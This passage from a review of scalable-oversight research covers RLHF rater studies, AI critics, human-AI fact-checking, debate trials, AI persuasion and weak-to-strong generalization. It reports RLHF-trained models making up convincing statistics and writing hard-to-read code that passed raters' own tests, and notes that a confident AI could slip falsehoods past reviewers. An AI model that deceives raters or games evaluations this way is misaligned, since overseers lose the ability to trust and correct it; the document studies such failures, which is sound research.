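RLHF raised the raters' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the answers were right. On the reading task, the share of wrong answers that raters accepted (the false positive rate) rose from 41% to 65% when Wen and colleagues trained the model on ratings for that task, and from 47% to 70% when they trained it on general chatbot preferences. On the programming task, it rose from 30% to 48%. After the task-specific training, raters misjudged 58.5% of the reading answers, more than the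 50% expected from random guessing.

The trained reading model made up more convincing evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, so raters had to rely on their own tests. Its faulty programs often passed all of those tests. In one example, a program passed every test its rater wrote but only 27% of the full set.

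This is judge hacking, and it happened even though nobody asked the models to deceive people. RLHF does not have to produce it. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for correct answers instead, the models got better at the tasks and misled raters far less often.

The models were small, and the time limits were tight. The programming reward imitated human raters instead of using their actual ratings. It checked whether a program passed the two simplest tests, because raters in a pilot study had mostly written simple tests. Raters with an hour per program might have caught more errors. But developers often train on much quicker judgements, from anonymous users who may spend about a minute on each.

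### AI critics

AI-assisted review can help raters if confirming a flaw is easier than finding it. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tested this on summaries. Some participants wrote summaries with a deliberate flaw that was hard to detect. Others listed the flaws they found in each summary, either alone or after seeing up to eight critiques from a model.

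Raters found the planted flaw 27% of the time without AI help and 45% of the time with it, and they spent about the same time on each critique either way. The share of their criticisms that the summary's author considered valid hardly changed (73% without help and 71% with it). But they made more criticisms with help, so the number of invalid ones rose from roughly 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

Saunders and colleagues also found signs that models can tell when an answer is poor but can't or don't explain why. Such a model is less useful to raters as a critic than it would be if it explained the problems it detects.

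In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to train a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to criticise computer code. They tested it on code written by ChatGPT in which contractors had planted subtle bugs. CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than paid human reviewers did, although the reviewers typically had five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each program. McAleese and colleagues think the reviewers caught fewer bugs mainly because they wrote short reviews, and partly because they did not know particular code libraries.

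CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. When reviewers started from its critique and could delete or edit its comments, their reviews were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own. These reviews contained fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's, but more than those of unaided reviewers. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), reviewers with this help outperformed those without it 60% of the time. Reviewers helped mainly by removing false alarms, and they seldom added a problem that CriticGPT had missed.

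McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a human rater had called flawless. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a person checked the answer again, and in 24% of these cases the critique led to a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, second raters lowered the rating that much only 6% of the time. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. Still, human raters had approved many flawed answers that went into training.

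The main tests used only code with known bugs, but false alarms are a bigger problem when most work is sound. Suppose 50 programs out of 1,000 have a serious bug, and a critic flags 90% of those and 20% of the others. It would raise 45 correct alarms and 190 false ones, so about four alarms in five would be false. A reviewer who notices this may stop reading the alarms carefully.

Newer critics may raise fewer false alarms, since most of the critiques in Marro and colleagues' mathematics experiment were right.

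### When the model already does better than its users

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) questioned whether participants in the 2022 experiment had evaluated what the model told them. They reanalysed the data and found that, on MMLU, participants who sent the model more than one message were less likely to answer correctly. This pattern fits a simple strategy in which participants gave their own answer when they knew it and copied the model's when they didn't, though harder questions may also have led to longer conversations.

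A rough calculation shows that this strategy could explain the whole gain. If participants either knew an answer or guessed among four options, their score of 57% without the model means that they knew 43% of the answers. The model also scored 57% when asked directly. If participants had copied its answer to every question they didn't know, and it was equally accurate on those questions, they would have scored about 76%, close to their actual score of 75%. This strategy beats the model alone only while people know some answers that the model gets wrong.

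Recchia and colleagues chose questions that few participants could answer, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, chatted with GPT-3.5 about them and could then change their answers. They knew the model was right most of the time. It was right on exactly three of each person's four questions.

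Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by always copying the model. They overruled the model in 72 of the 192 cases where it was wrong (38%) and, judging by the overall score, in about 100 of the 576 cases where it was right (about 18%). They could therefore tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, but because the model was right three times as often as it was wrong, they still rejected more right answers than wrong ones.

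The more accurate a model is, the harder it is for people to improve on its answers. If a model is right 75% of the time, raters who overrule it gain accuracy only if they are more than three times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. If it is right 95% of the time, they must be more than 19 times as likely.

Half of the participants first read arguments that the model had written for both options, much as in a one-round debate. They did better than the other participants when the model was wrong, but their overall score was not reliably higher (73%, against 69% for the others). Many of those who successfully overruled the model had caught it contradicting itself. They would have fewer such chances with a more consistent model, even when it was wrong.

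The second study gave people more time and better tools. Its 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on similar topics. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, which were right 75% of the time, and then researched online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received a checklist that GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer.

Participants with the list scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%. More than 1,600 hours of research produced no better results than accepting every answer GPT-4 gave. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested points were likely to help, and working through the list may have left participants less time to follow their own ideas.

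After their research, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. Someone who confirms three true statements in a wrong answer may trust its conclusion more. Offering some participants a $15 bonus per correct answer did not prevent this.

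Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer and scored 73% on average. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. The group is too small to show that people do better without AI, but its results suggest that skilled researchers may be worth finding.

Both studies tested simple kinds of help on two-option questions, using models that are now old. Newer models could suggest better points to check, but they could also defend wrong answers more convincingly. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using an oversight method had beaten people who simply consulted a modern frontier model.

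### Dividing the work between people and AI

One alternative is to ask people only about the cases where they are likely to do better than the AI. A review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, cited by Recchia and colleagues, gives this some general support. Combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, but they did better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI to begin with.

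*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested such a division at Google DeepMind, using 1,918 factual sentences from answers by Gemini, the company's chatbot. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict on each sentence. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and measured its confidence by the share of usable runs that agreed. If 62% or fewer agreed, people decided by majority vote instead.

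The AI was confident about 1,638 sentences and unsure about the other 280. The published percentages imply the following numbers of correct verdicts:

| | AI confident (1,638) | AI unsure (280) | All (1,918) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 1,513 (92%) | 169 (60.5%) | 1,682 (87.7%) |
| People alone | 1,346 (82%) | 200 (71.3%) | 1,546 (80.6%) |
| AI where confident, people elsewhere | 1,513 (92%) | 200 (71.3%) | 1,713 (89.3%) |

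Both people and the AI were less accurate on the sentences the AI was unsure about, but people's accuracy fell by much less. Giving those 280 sentences to people added 31 correct verdicts, even though people were less accurate than the AI overall. An appendix to the paper puts people's overall accuracy at 84.7%, but even at that figure they would have been less accurate than the AI on the sentences it was confident about.

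A serious limitation of this division is that no person sees the sentences the AI is confident about, which contained 125 of its 236 errors. Even if human raters had judged the other 280 sentences perfectly, total accuracy would have risen only to 93.5%. An AI system trying to get a false statement accepted could succeed by appearing confident.

### When help leads to over-reliance

Jain and colleagues then tried to make people more accurate on the 280 hard sentences by showing them parts of the AI's work. Separate groups of about 70 people saw different amounts of that work. They define over-reliance as people doing worse with help from an AI that is wrong than they would have done without help. Unlike automation bias in general, over-reliance in this sense can be measured only by comparison with a group that works alone.

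| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71% | 61% | 67% |
| Search results and quotations | 79% | 64% | 73% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 70% |

The 45% is calculated from the other figures. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts followed it whether it was right or wrong, and overall did not do significantly better than raters without help. Raters who saw only the search results and quotations had to reach their own conclusions. They did better when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong. Raters who saw the AI argue for both verdicts did not rely on it too much, but they were no more accurate than raters without help.

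Adding the quotations to the division of work raised its overall accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%. Part of this gain may have come from practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part again.

In a later round, the raters had become more skilled. They now scored 74% on the hard sentences without help, and the quotations no longer made a significant difference. Showing them everything, including the AI's confidence, lowered their accuracy to 70%. Dividing the work still helped, with an overall accuracy of 90.3% when people had no AI help. So a company that tested a form of help on new raters would have to retest it as they gained experience and whenever the AI changed.

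### Testing without an answer key

All of these experiments depend on knowing the correct answers, so they cannot show whether AI help works on questions that nobody can settle. Jain and colleagues, for example, had three trained fact-checkers judge each sentence. Without those judgements, they could not have found that people did better than the AI when the AI was unsure.

Without an answer key, the experiment would have shown only where people and the AI disagreed. Suppose they had disagreed on 100 of the 280 hard sentences. Letting people overrule the AI would produce 30 more correct verdicts if people were right on 65 of those sentences, but 30 fewer if they were right on only 35. The ratings would be the same in both cases.

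Developers could choose a method using questions with known answers and then apply it to harder ones. This assumes that the AI's confidence remains a good guide to its accuracy, and that people still do better where it is unsure. Jain and colleagues expect correct answers from experts to become harder to obtain as AI improves, and suggest that moral questions may already have no good source of correct answers.

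Leike's proposal to plant errors is only a partial solution, because success at detecting planted errors may not extend to the errors that training produces. Wen and colleagues tried a method that uses a model's internal activity to detect faulty code. In earlier work, the method had been almost perfect on a model deliberately trained to write such code, but it did little better than guessing on programs from Wen and colleagues' RLHF-trained model. Human raters who do well on planted errors could also miss the errors that training produces.

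## Experiments in which people judge debates between AI systems

People who see a single AI system's reasoning often follow it whether it is right or wrong. Debate adds a second system that is rewarded for exposing the first one's errors. Researchers have tested in several trials whether this leads people to the right verdict.

### How a debate trial works

Experimenters choose a question with two possible answers and know which is right. They assign one answer to each debater, so one debater has to argue for the wrong answer. Before the debate starts, the judge says which answer she believes. The debaters then exchange arguments, typically for three rounds, and she chooses again. Her first choice matters because a judge who is right after the debate may have known the answer beforehand.

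A debate also gives the judge more to read, which might help her even if the debaters' disagreement did not. Most trials therefore compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues unopposed for one answer. That answer is wrong half the time, so a judge who always believed the consultant would do no better than chance.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which the rater depends on one expert who may be arguing for something false. Ordinary AI assistants are right more than half the time on many questions, so it is easier for debate to outperform consultancy than to outperform an assistant that is trying to answer correctly.

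### Debates about a text the judge cannot read

Early trials found no benefit from debate. Parrish and colleagues reported in 2022 that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes these as short debates without full access to the information.

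Michael and colleagues used questions about science-fiction stories from the QuALITY dataset. The debaters could read the stories and quote short passages to the judge, who could not read them. Software marked genuine quotations so the judge knew they were real. The debaters in the main trial were people, many of them from a university debating team, who stood in for future AI systems.

The judge assigned a probability to each answer and decided when to end the debate. Her score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability she assigned to the right answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. Stopping at once with 50% on each answer scored −1. Before any deduction, putting 90% on the right answer scored about −0.15 and putting 10% on it scored about −3.3. This rewarded her for reporting her doubts honestly and for stopping when she was unlikely to learn much from another round.

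Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Consultants who argued for the wrong answer persuaded the judge 40% of the time, often by withholding the decisive passage, which an opponent could have quoted. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the debater with the right answer had failed to use important evidence, so better debaters might have raised accuracy further.

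With GPT-4 as the debater, debate had no advantage (78% accuracy, against 80% for consultancy). GPT-4 quoted less of the story and was bad at defending false answers. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better arguments from a newer version of GPT-4 by generating 16 at a time and keeping the one that another model rated most persuasive. Human judges then chose the correct answer 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy, and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. Judges who could question the debaters did no better than those who read a finished transcript, which is cheaper to judge.

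These gains show that debate can bring out facts that judges lack. They are weaker evidence that debate helps judges evaluate work they can read in full but cannot follow, such as a difficult proof. People who read the stories without a time limit answered such questions correctly about nine times in ten, so the judges could probably have understood the evidence if they had seen it. One well-chosen quotation could settle a debate. An accurate quotation from an immunology paper does not help a judge who cannot tell what it implies.

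The trials also depended on the marked quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a debater could have invented a different story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge could not have found out.

### Claims on which people already have opinions

Judges in the story debates had no reason to prefer either answer. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) instead used claims about COVID-19, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. Half of the 68 judges held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptics. GPT-4o argued both sides and could cite scientific sources.

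Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies. Consultancy harmed accuracy most among people who had initially been right. When a consultant argued for the wrong answer, only 49% of them kept their own. Among people with mainstream views, final accuracy was 15 percentage points higher with debate than with consultancy. Among sceptics, the difference was 4.7 points and not statistically significant.

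People's confidence was also more realistic after debate than after consultancy. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. The score was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Someone who always said 50% would score 0.25, which is better than people did after consultancy.

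### Debates about unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues' experiments, published in October 2026, had 507 participants in all. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as 3D-printed organs. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, each taking three turns of at most 100 words. One question was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or merely lost interest after some exploratory research. One copy cited Concorde, and the other insisted that there had been nothing to ban. Each participant judged only one debate, and the researchers told them not to look anything up.

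Among the 92 people who answered a question before and after judging a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. Among the 80 who questioned a consultant instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, although their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

The debate group started below 50% partly because the researchers had balanced it so that about half held a false general belief, for instance that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. If the debates had only confused people into guessing at random, the group's accuracy would still have risen to about 50%. But the individual changes suggest that people were not just guessing. Of the 38 people who began with the right answer, only 4 abandoned it, while 19 of the 54 who began with the wrong answer corrected it. Random guessing would have changed about half the answers in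 each group. After consultancy, 18 of 41 people abandoned a right answer and 16 of 39 corrected a wrong one, so the consultant moved people away from the truth about as easily as towards it.

Even so, 57.6% accuracy is low for a choice between two statements. With 92 judges, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 67%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. Judges who began with the false general belief improved from 20% to 44%, still worse than guessing. A developer who used these verdicts to train debaters would reward the wrong debater about 42% of the time.

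Five commercial models got 85% to 93% of the questions right before seeing any debate, so participants would have done much better by asking an AI system directly. Debate may still be useful, because it is meant to help when people have no good reason to trust the system's answer. But the trial is no evidence for using debate where an ordinary answer is already reliable.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether people learned something more general from a debate by having another 89 participants read one and then answer a different question on the same topic. They scored 58.4%, which was not significantly above chance, compared with 50.6% on the debated question before reading the debate. Their final accuracy was close to that of people who answered the debated question, which Carro and colleagues take as a sign that the benefit carries over. The samples are too small to show this, since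 the true difference between the groups could be as large as 13 to 15 points in either direction.

| Trial | Debaters | Without help, or beforehand | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | about 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 61% to 63% | 60% | 70% |
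| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 51% (consultancy), 41% (debate) | 49% | 58% |

Debate worked best when judges could rely on genuine quotations from a text that contained the answer. In Carro and colleagues' debates, a judge who had never heard of Concorde could only weigh one debater's claims against the other's. This probably explains part of the difference in results, but the trials also differed in other ways. For example, Khan and colleagues trained 30 judges and kept 21, while Carro and colleagues used members of the public who judged one debate each.

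### Panels of judges

Mediocre judges can form a good jury if they make different mistakes. If each judge is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority vote is right 65% of the time with three judges and 75% of the time with eleven.

Carro and colleagues tested panels by sorting existing participants into 72 groups of three who had read a debate on the same question. Under majority voting, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When more confident judges' votes counted for more, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result for human judges in the study. Both gains were statistically significant. The participants never judged as panels, so a trial that set up panels in advance would be stronger evidence.

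Discussing a debate with each other did not make judges more accurate. In a separate experiment, people read a debate and then discussed it in small groups for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63.0% before discussion and 62.2% after, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Voting without discussion is also easier to arrange, because the judges do not have to be available at the same time.

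Larger panels might do better still, but everyone on a panel reads the same debate. If the debater with the right answer argues badly, most of the judges may choose the wrong answer.

### Rhetoric that moves the verdict

A judge can also pick the wrong side because it argues more impressively. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, also from October 2026, describes an experiment in which 369 people each judged one debate about a detective story. One AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both drew on the same facts, and the judges had not read the story.

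The researchers wrote one plain debate for each of four stories, then made 64 altered versions in which one side used a rhetorical technique. That side might add unnecessary detail, use forensic-sounding jargon, commit logical fallacies, or keep returning to the facts it had presented first. In half of the altered versions, the side using the technique accused the real culprit.

The side that spoke first won 67% of the verdicts when it used a technique and 50% when its opponent did. The average shift towards the side using the technique was half of that difference, or 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points. None was statistically significant alone, because each was based on only about 75 people.

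There are two reasons to treat the 8.6 points with caution. First, the researchers kept an altered debate only if it moved at least one of six AI models towards the side with the technique and moved none away, and they regenerated the rest. Rhetoric not selected this way might have less effect. But training debaters to win would also select for whatever persuades judges, and those judges could be humans rather than AI models. Second, the first speaker won 71% of the plain debates, so compared with those, rhetoric helped the second speaker a great deal and the first speaker not at all. This may be chance, since only 72 people judged a plain debate.

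People who recognised a rhetorical technique were less swayed by it, but they were not better judges. The 30% who could say afterwards which debater had used a technique sided with that debater 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. They identified the culprit about as often as the others did (52% against 51%). Some of them may have held the technique against a debater who was right.

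Judges were also right more often when the truthful side spoke first (63%) than when it spoke second (41%). Each story kept the same speaking order throughout, so this gap may not show a serious flaw in debate. The two stories in which the truthful side spoke second may have been harder.

In the detective debates, the most confident judges were right less than half the time. But in Carro and colleagues' experiments, accuracy was 61% for all judges and 74% for those who were at least 75% confident. Weighting votes by confidence is therefore risky until someone has checked that confident judges are more accurate on the questions being judged.

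### Why both October results can be true

Carro and colleagues measured whether people are more accurate after a debate than before it, while the detective experiment tested whether style changes the verdict when the facts stay the same. A debate can make people more accurate overall even if the better speaker's style sways some verdicts.

The detective experiment also gave rhetoric to the truthful side as often as to the other side, so its effects on accuracy largely cancelled out. Judges identified the culprit about half the time with or without rhetoric. In training, the effect would depend on which side used rhetoric more. If the 8.6-point shift applied to Carro and colleagues' debates, accuracy would drop from 57.6% to 49% when only the false side used rhetoric and rise to about 66% when only the truthful side did. If both sides used it, the effects might cancel out, but a debater without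 good evidence may have more to gain from sounding impressive.

A combined trial could settle this by recording judges' verdicts before and after each debate, as Carro and colleagues did, and randomly assigning judges to debates in which neither side, only the truthful side, only the false side, or both sides use added rhetoric. It should also vary the speaking order within each question. The group in which both sides use rhetoric is the most important, because training would probably teach both debaters the same tricks. If judges in that group were as accurate as those who saw no added rhetoric, the tricks would matter little when both sides used them.

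To have an 80% chance of detecting an 8.6-point difference between two groups, such a trial would need about 500 judges in each, more than five times the number who judged Carro and colleagues' main debates.

### Whether truth keeps its advantage as debaters improve

Irving and colleagues based their case for debate on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Even if that holds for today's debaters, it may not hold for much more persuasive ones, and AI systems are already very persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had leading models and people try to change strangers' views on British policy questions. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had researched the issues in advance and could win cash prizes.

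The elite debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI models moved it by 4.6 points more. In another experiment, AI persuaded people to give 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity than they otherwise would have, while professional fundraisers persuaded them to give 7 pence more. The effect on opinions had mostly faded when the researchers asked again five to ten months later, but that would matter little in a debate, because the judge gives her verdict straight away.

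The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the elite debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had spent eight hours studying how it argued. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the number of factual claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims alone accounted for 75%, so false claims seem to have persuaded people too. Listeners rarely noticed the false claims, and the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether listeners thought their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

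These conversations resemble consultancy more than debate, because no opponent was there to object. The questions were also about policy, where there is often no correct answer. The experiments do suggest that people cannot be relied on to notice falsehoods by themselves, so any advantage for truth in a debate has to come from an opponent's objections or from evidence the judge can check.

Some evidence suggests that an opponent is enough to change the effect of persuasive skill. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges reached more accurate verdicts when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate ones when consultants, who argue without an opponent, were more persuasive. Michael and colleagues found the same pattern with human judges. When skilled humans argued instead of GPT-4, accuracy was higher in debates (84% against 78%) and lower in consultancies (74% against 80%), though these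 differences could be due to chance. But both trials had marked quotations, which help the truthful side most.

Length limits should also help, since they remove the AI's advantage in volume, but a false claim can still be much shorter than its refutation. If a debater fits ten false claims into 100 words and each takes 50 words to refute, an opponent with the same limit can answer only two. The dishonest debater will then win if the judge counts unanswered claims, but lose if the judge stops trusting a debater after one proven lie.

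Michael and colleagues' judges usually turned against a debater they had caught in an obvious lie, without being told to. This habit works only if truthful debaters rarely make mistakes. In at least one of the debates, the debater with the right answer had misread the story, and the judge voted for the wrong side.

Irving and colleagues proposed training debaters on the verdicts of human judges, but none of these trials did so. This matters because training for human approval made wrong answers more convincing in Wen and colleagues' experiment with RLHF, which had no opposing debater. Repeating that experiment with an opponent would show whether the opponent's objections improve as fast as the false arguments.

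## Experiments in which a weak model trains a stronger one

In all the experiments with human judges, the researchers knew the right answers. The most important trial would have people supervise a system that is better than every expert at almost everything, but nobody can run it yet because nobody could grade the results. Researchers can instead use a small AI model in place of the human and a larger model in place of the superhuman system. People who know the answers then check how well the supervision worked.

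In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this design. They trained strong models on a weak model's labels to see whether the strong models would copy its mistakes or become more accurate than it was. Unlike debate and AI-assisted review, which are meant to improve the supervisor's verdicts, this method leaves them flawed and works only if the strong model is more accurate than the labels it learns from. If it is, people could train a system to be right about things they often get wrong, and their failure to spot errors (premise 4 of the argument) would matter less.

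The way language models learn gives some reason to expect this. In pretraining, a model learns to predict huge amounts of text and picks up many abilities. In fine-tuning, a much shorter stage, it learns which of them to use. Burns and colleagues argue that a model able to write complicated code should also have some idea of whether the code does what the user wanted. If so, the weak labels only need to bring out an ability the model already has.

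### The procedure and its score

The experiment has five steps:

1. Fine-tune a small model on half of a dataset, using the correct labels. This model is the weak supervisor.
2. Have the weak supervisor label the other half.
3. Fine-tune a large pretrained model, the student, on those weak labels.
4. Fine-tune a second copy of the large model on the correct labels. Its score is the ceiling, an estimate of how well the student could have done.
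5. Test all three models on new questions.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance between the weak supervisor and the ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of the test questions right, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%. The student has gained 12 of a possible 20 points, so the PGR is 60%. A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and a student that does worse has a negative PGR.

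A high PGR doesn't make a system reliable. The student in this example still gets 28% of the questions wrong, and it would get 20% wrong even with a PGR of 100%. Calculating PGR also requires correct labels, which nobody would have for superhuman work, so a developer could train a system this way and have no direct way to measure how well it had worked.

### Results on three kinds of task

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family. The largest took about ten million times as much computing power to pretrain as the smallest. They tested the models on three kinds of task: answering 22 sets of yes-or-no questions about language, ethics and common sense; finding the best move in chess puzzles; and reward modelling, which meant predicting which of two ChatGPT answers a human rater had preferred.

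| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | Most successful remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions | above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | rewarding confidence: from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles | near 0 with the weakest supervisors, above 40% for small gaps | training through models of intermediate size |
| Reward modelling | about 10%, almost never above 20% | extra training on the conversations: 10 to 20 points more |

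Students did better than their supervisors in nearly every case. On the language questions, larger students also recovered more of the gap, which is encouraging for supervising ever stronger systems. In chess, larger students recovered less of it, and fine-tuning on labels from very weak supervisors made some students play worse than the same model without fine-tuning.

Crossing the gap between the weak and strong models in small steps improved the results on chess puzzles. The weakest model trained a slightly stronger one, which labelled new puzzles for the next, and so on up to the largest. Some researchers hope to supervise superhuman AI in this way, with each generation helping to align its successor. But the method helped only a little on the language questions and not at all in reward modelling.

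The poor result on reward modelling matters most for current practice, because RLHF depends on reward models. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF will probably work badly for superhuman models. They could not explain why reward modelling went so much worse than the language questions. Giving the student extra training on the conversation text, without the raters' preferences, helped somewhat. They reached 30% to 40% only when they also stopped training at the best point, which they identified using the correct labels.

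### Letting the student disagree

The remedy that worked so well on the language questions is the auxiliary confidence loss. A loss is the quantity that training tries to reduce, here the distance between the student's answer and a target. In ordinary fine-tuning, the target is the weak label. The auxiliary confidence loss mixes the weak label with the student's own current answer, rounded to a firm yes or no:

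target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's rounded answer

Suppose the weak supervisor gives a statement a 30% chance of being true and the student gives it 90%. Ordinary fine-tuning pulls the student down towards 30%. The added term instead gives weight α to the student's own answer, rounded up to 100%. With α at 0.75, the value for the largest students, the target is 0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 100%, or 82.5%, so the student can still rate the statement as probably true. α starts at zero, so that the student can first learn the task from the supervisor's labels, and rises over the first fifth of training.

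This works only if the student's confident opinions are mostly right, because the formula also reinforces its confident mistakes. For small students, the loss did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning. The rounding also relied on half the statements in each batch being true. Burns and colleagues had balanced their datasets to make this roughly true, but a developer who didn't know the answers would have to estimate the proportion. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) tried the loss on much smaller models, with α at 0.2, and found only a slight improvement.

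### When a student can do better than its teacher

Whether a student model surpasses its teacher depends on the kind of mistakes the teacher makes. Suppose the teacher mislabels 300 of 1,000 true-or-false questions. If those 300 are random, no rule predicts them, so the student fits the labels best by learning to answer correctly. Its answers then match only 700 of the labels, but it can end up far more accurate than its teacher. If the teacher instead mislabels exactly the 300 longest questions, the student can fit all 1,000 labels by learning to give the wrong answer to long questions and the right answer to the rest. A student that learns this rule is 70% accurate, like its teacher.

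Burns and colleagues tested this with sets of labels that had the same number of errors but different patterns of error. Students recovered from random errors much better than from errors that were easy to predict. In the most extreme test, the researchers added the weak supervisor's label to every question, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The student could match its training labels perfectly by repeating the hint. Average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2% with ordinary fine-tuning, and from about 80% to 4.6% with the confidence loss.

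Even without such a hint, students tended to learn the task first and the teacher's mistakes later. When the gap between the models was large, accuracy often peaked and then fell before the student had seen all its training examples once. Stopping at the peak would have added about 15 points of PGR on the language questions, but finding the peak requires correct labels. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes a mathematical model in which a student can surpass a teacher of equal capacity when it gets an intermediate number of examples, and cites language-model experiments in which too many examples eventually eliminated the gain. If human errors are systematic, collecting more human ratings could therefore make a strong system worse.

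Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved how much a student must gain under certain conditions. Their theorem concerns tasks with numerical answers, where the error is the average squared difference between two sets of answers:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

The misfit is the average squared difference between the student's answers and the teacher's labels after training. Suppose a strong student model identifies two descriptions as the same walk, so it always gives both the same duration. The walk takes 5 hours, but the teacher labels one description 4 hours and the other 8. The student minimises the misfit by answering 6 for both. The teacher's error is (1 + 9) / 2 = 5, the misfit is (4 + 4) / 2 = 4, and the student's error is 1, which equals the teacher's error minus the misfit. The student is more accurate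 because it gives both descriptions the same duration and the teacher doesn't. If the teacher had labelled both descriptions 8 hours, the student would have answered 8, the misfit would have been zero, and the student would have been no more accurate than the teacher.

The theorem assumes that the student can learn the correct rule, and that it can also learn any weighted average of two rules it can learn. The second condition holds when training adjusts only the last layer of the network, whereas Burns and colleagues mostly adjusted the whole network. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extended the result to classification, using an unusual training objective.

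The theorem would be hard to use to check a superhuman student. Anyone can measure the misfit without knowing the answers, but a student can also disagree with its teacher because it has learned the wrong task. The theorem assumes this has not happened, and a developer without correct answers could not easily confirm that assumption.

*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proved in a simplified model that pretraining can put the student close enough to the right rule for weak labels to help. Training on those labels then improves the student up to a limit that depends on the supervisor's bias. This fits the experiments, in which random errors did little harm but predictable ones did a lot.

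### Unfamiliar data

In the original experiments, the weak supervisor labelled questions much like those it had trained on, but human supervisors of advanced AI will often face unfamiliar work. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a radiologist who has to read scans from a different machine.

In one experiment, a weak model was trained on ordinary photographs and then labeled distorted ones to train a stronger model. The student did worse than its teacher on 11 of 19 kinds of distortion, although with the same models it had outperformed its teacher on ordinary photographs (a positive PGR).

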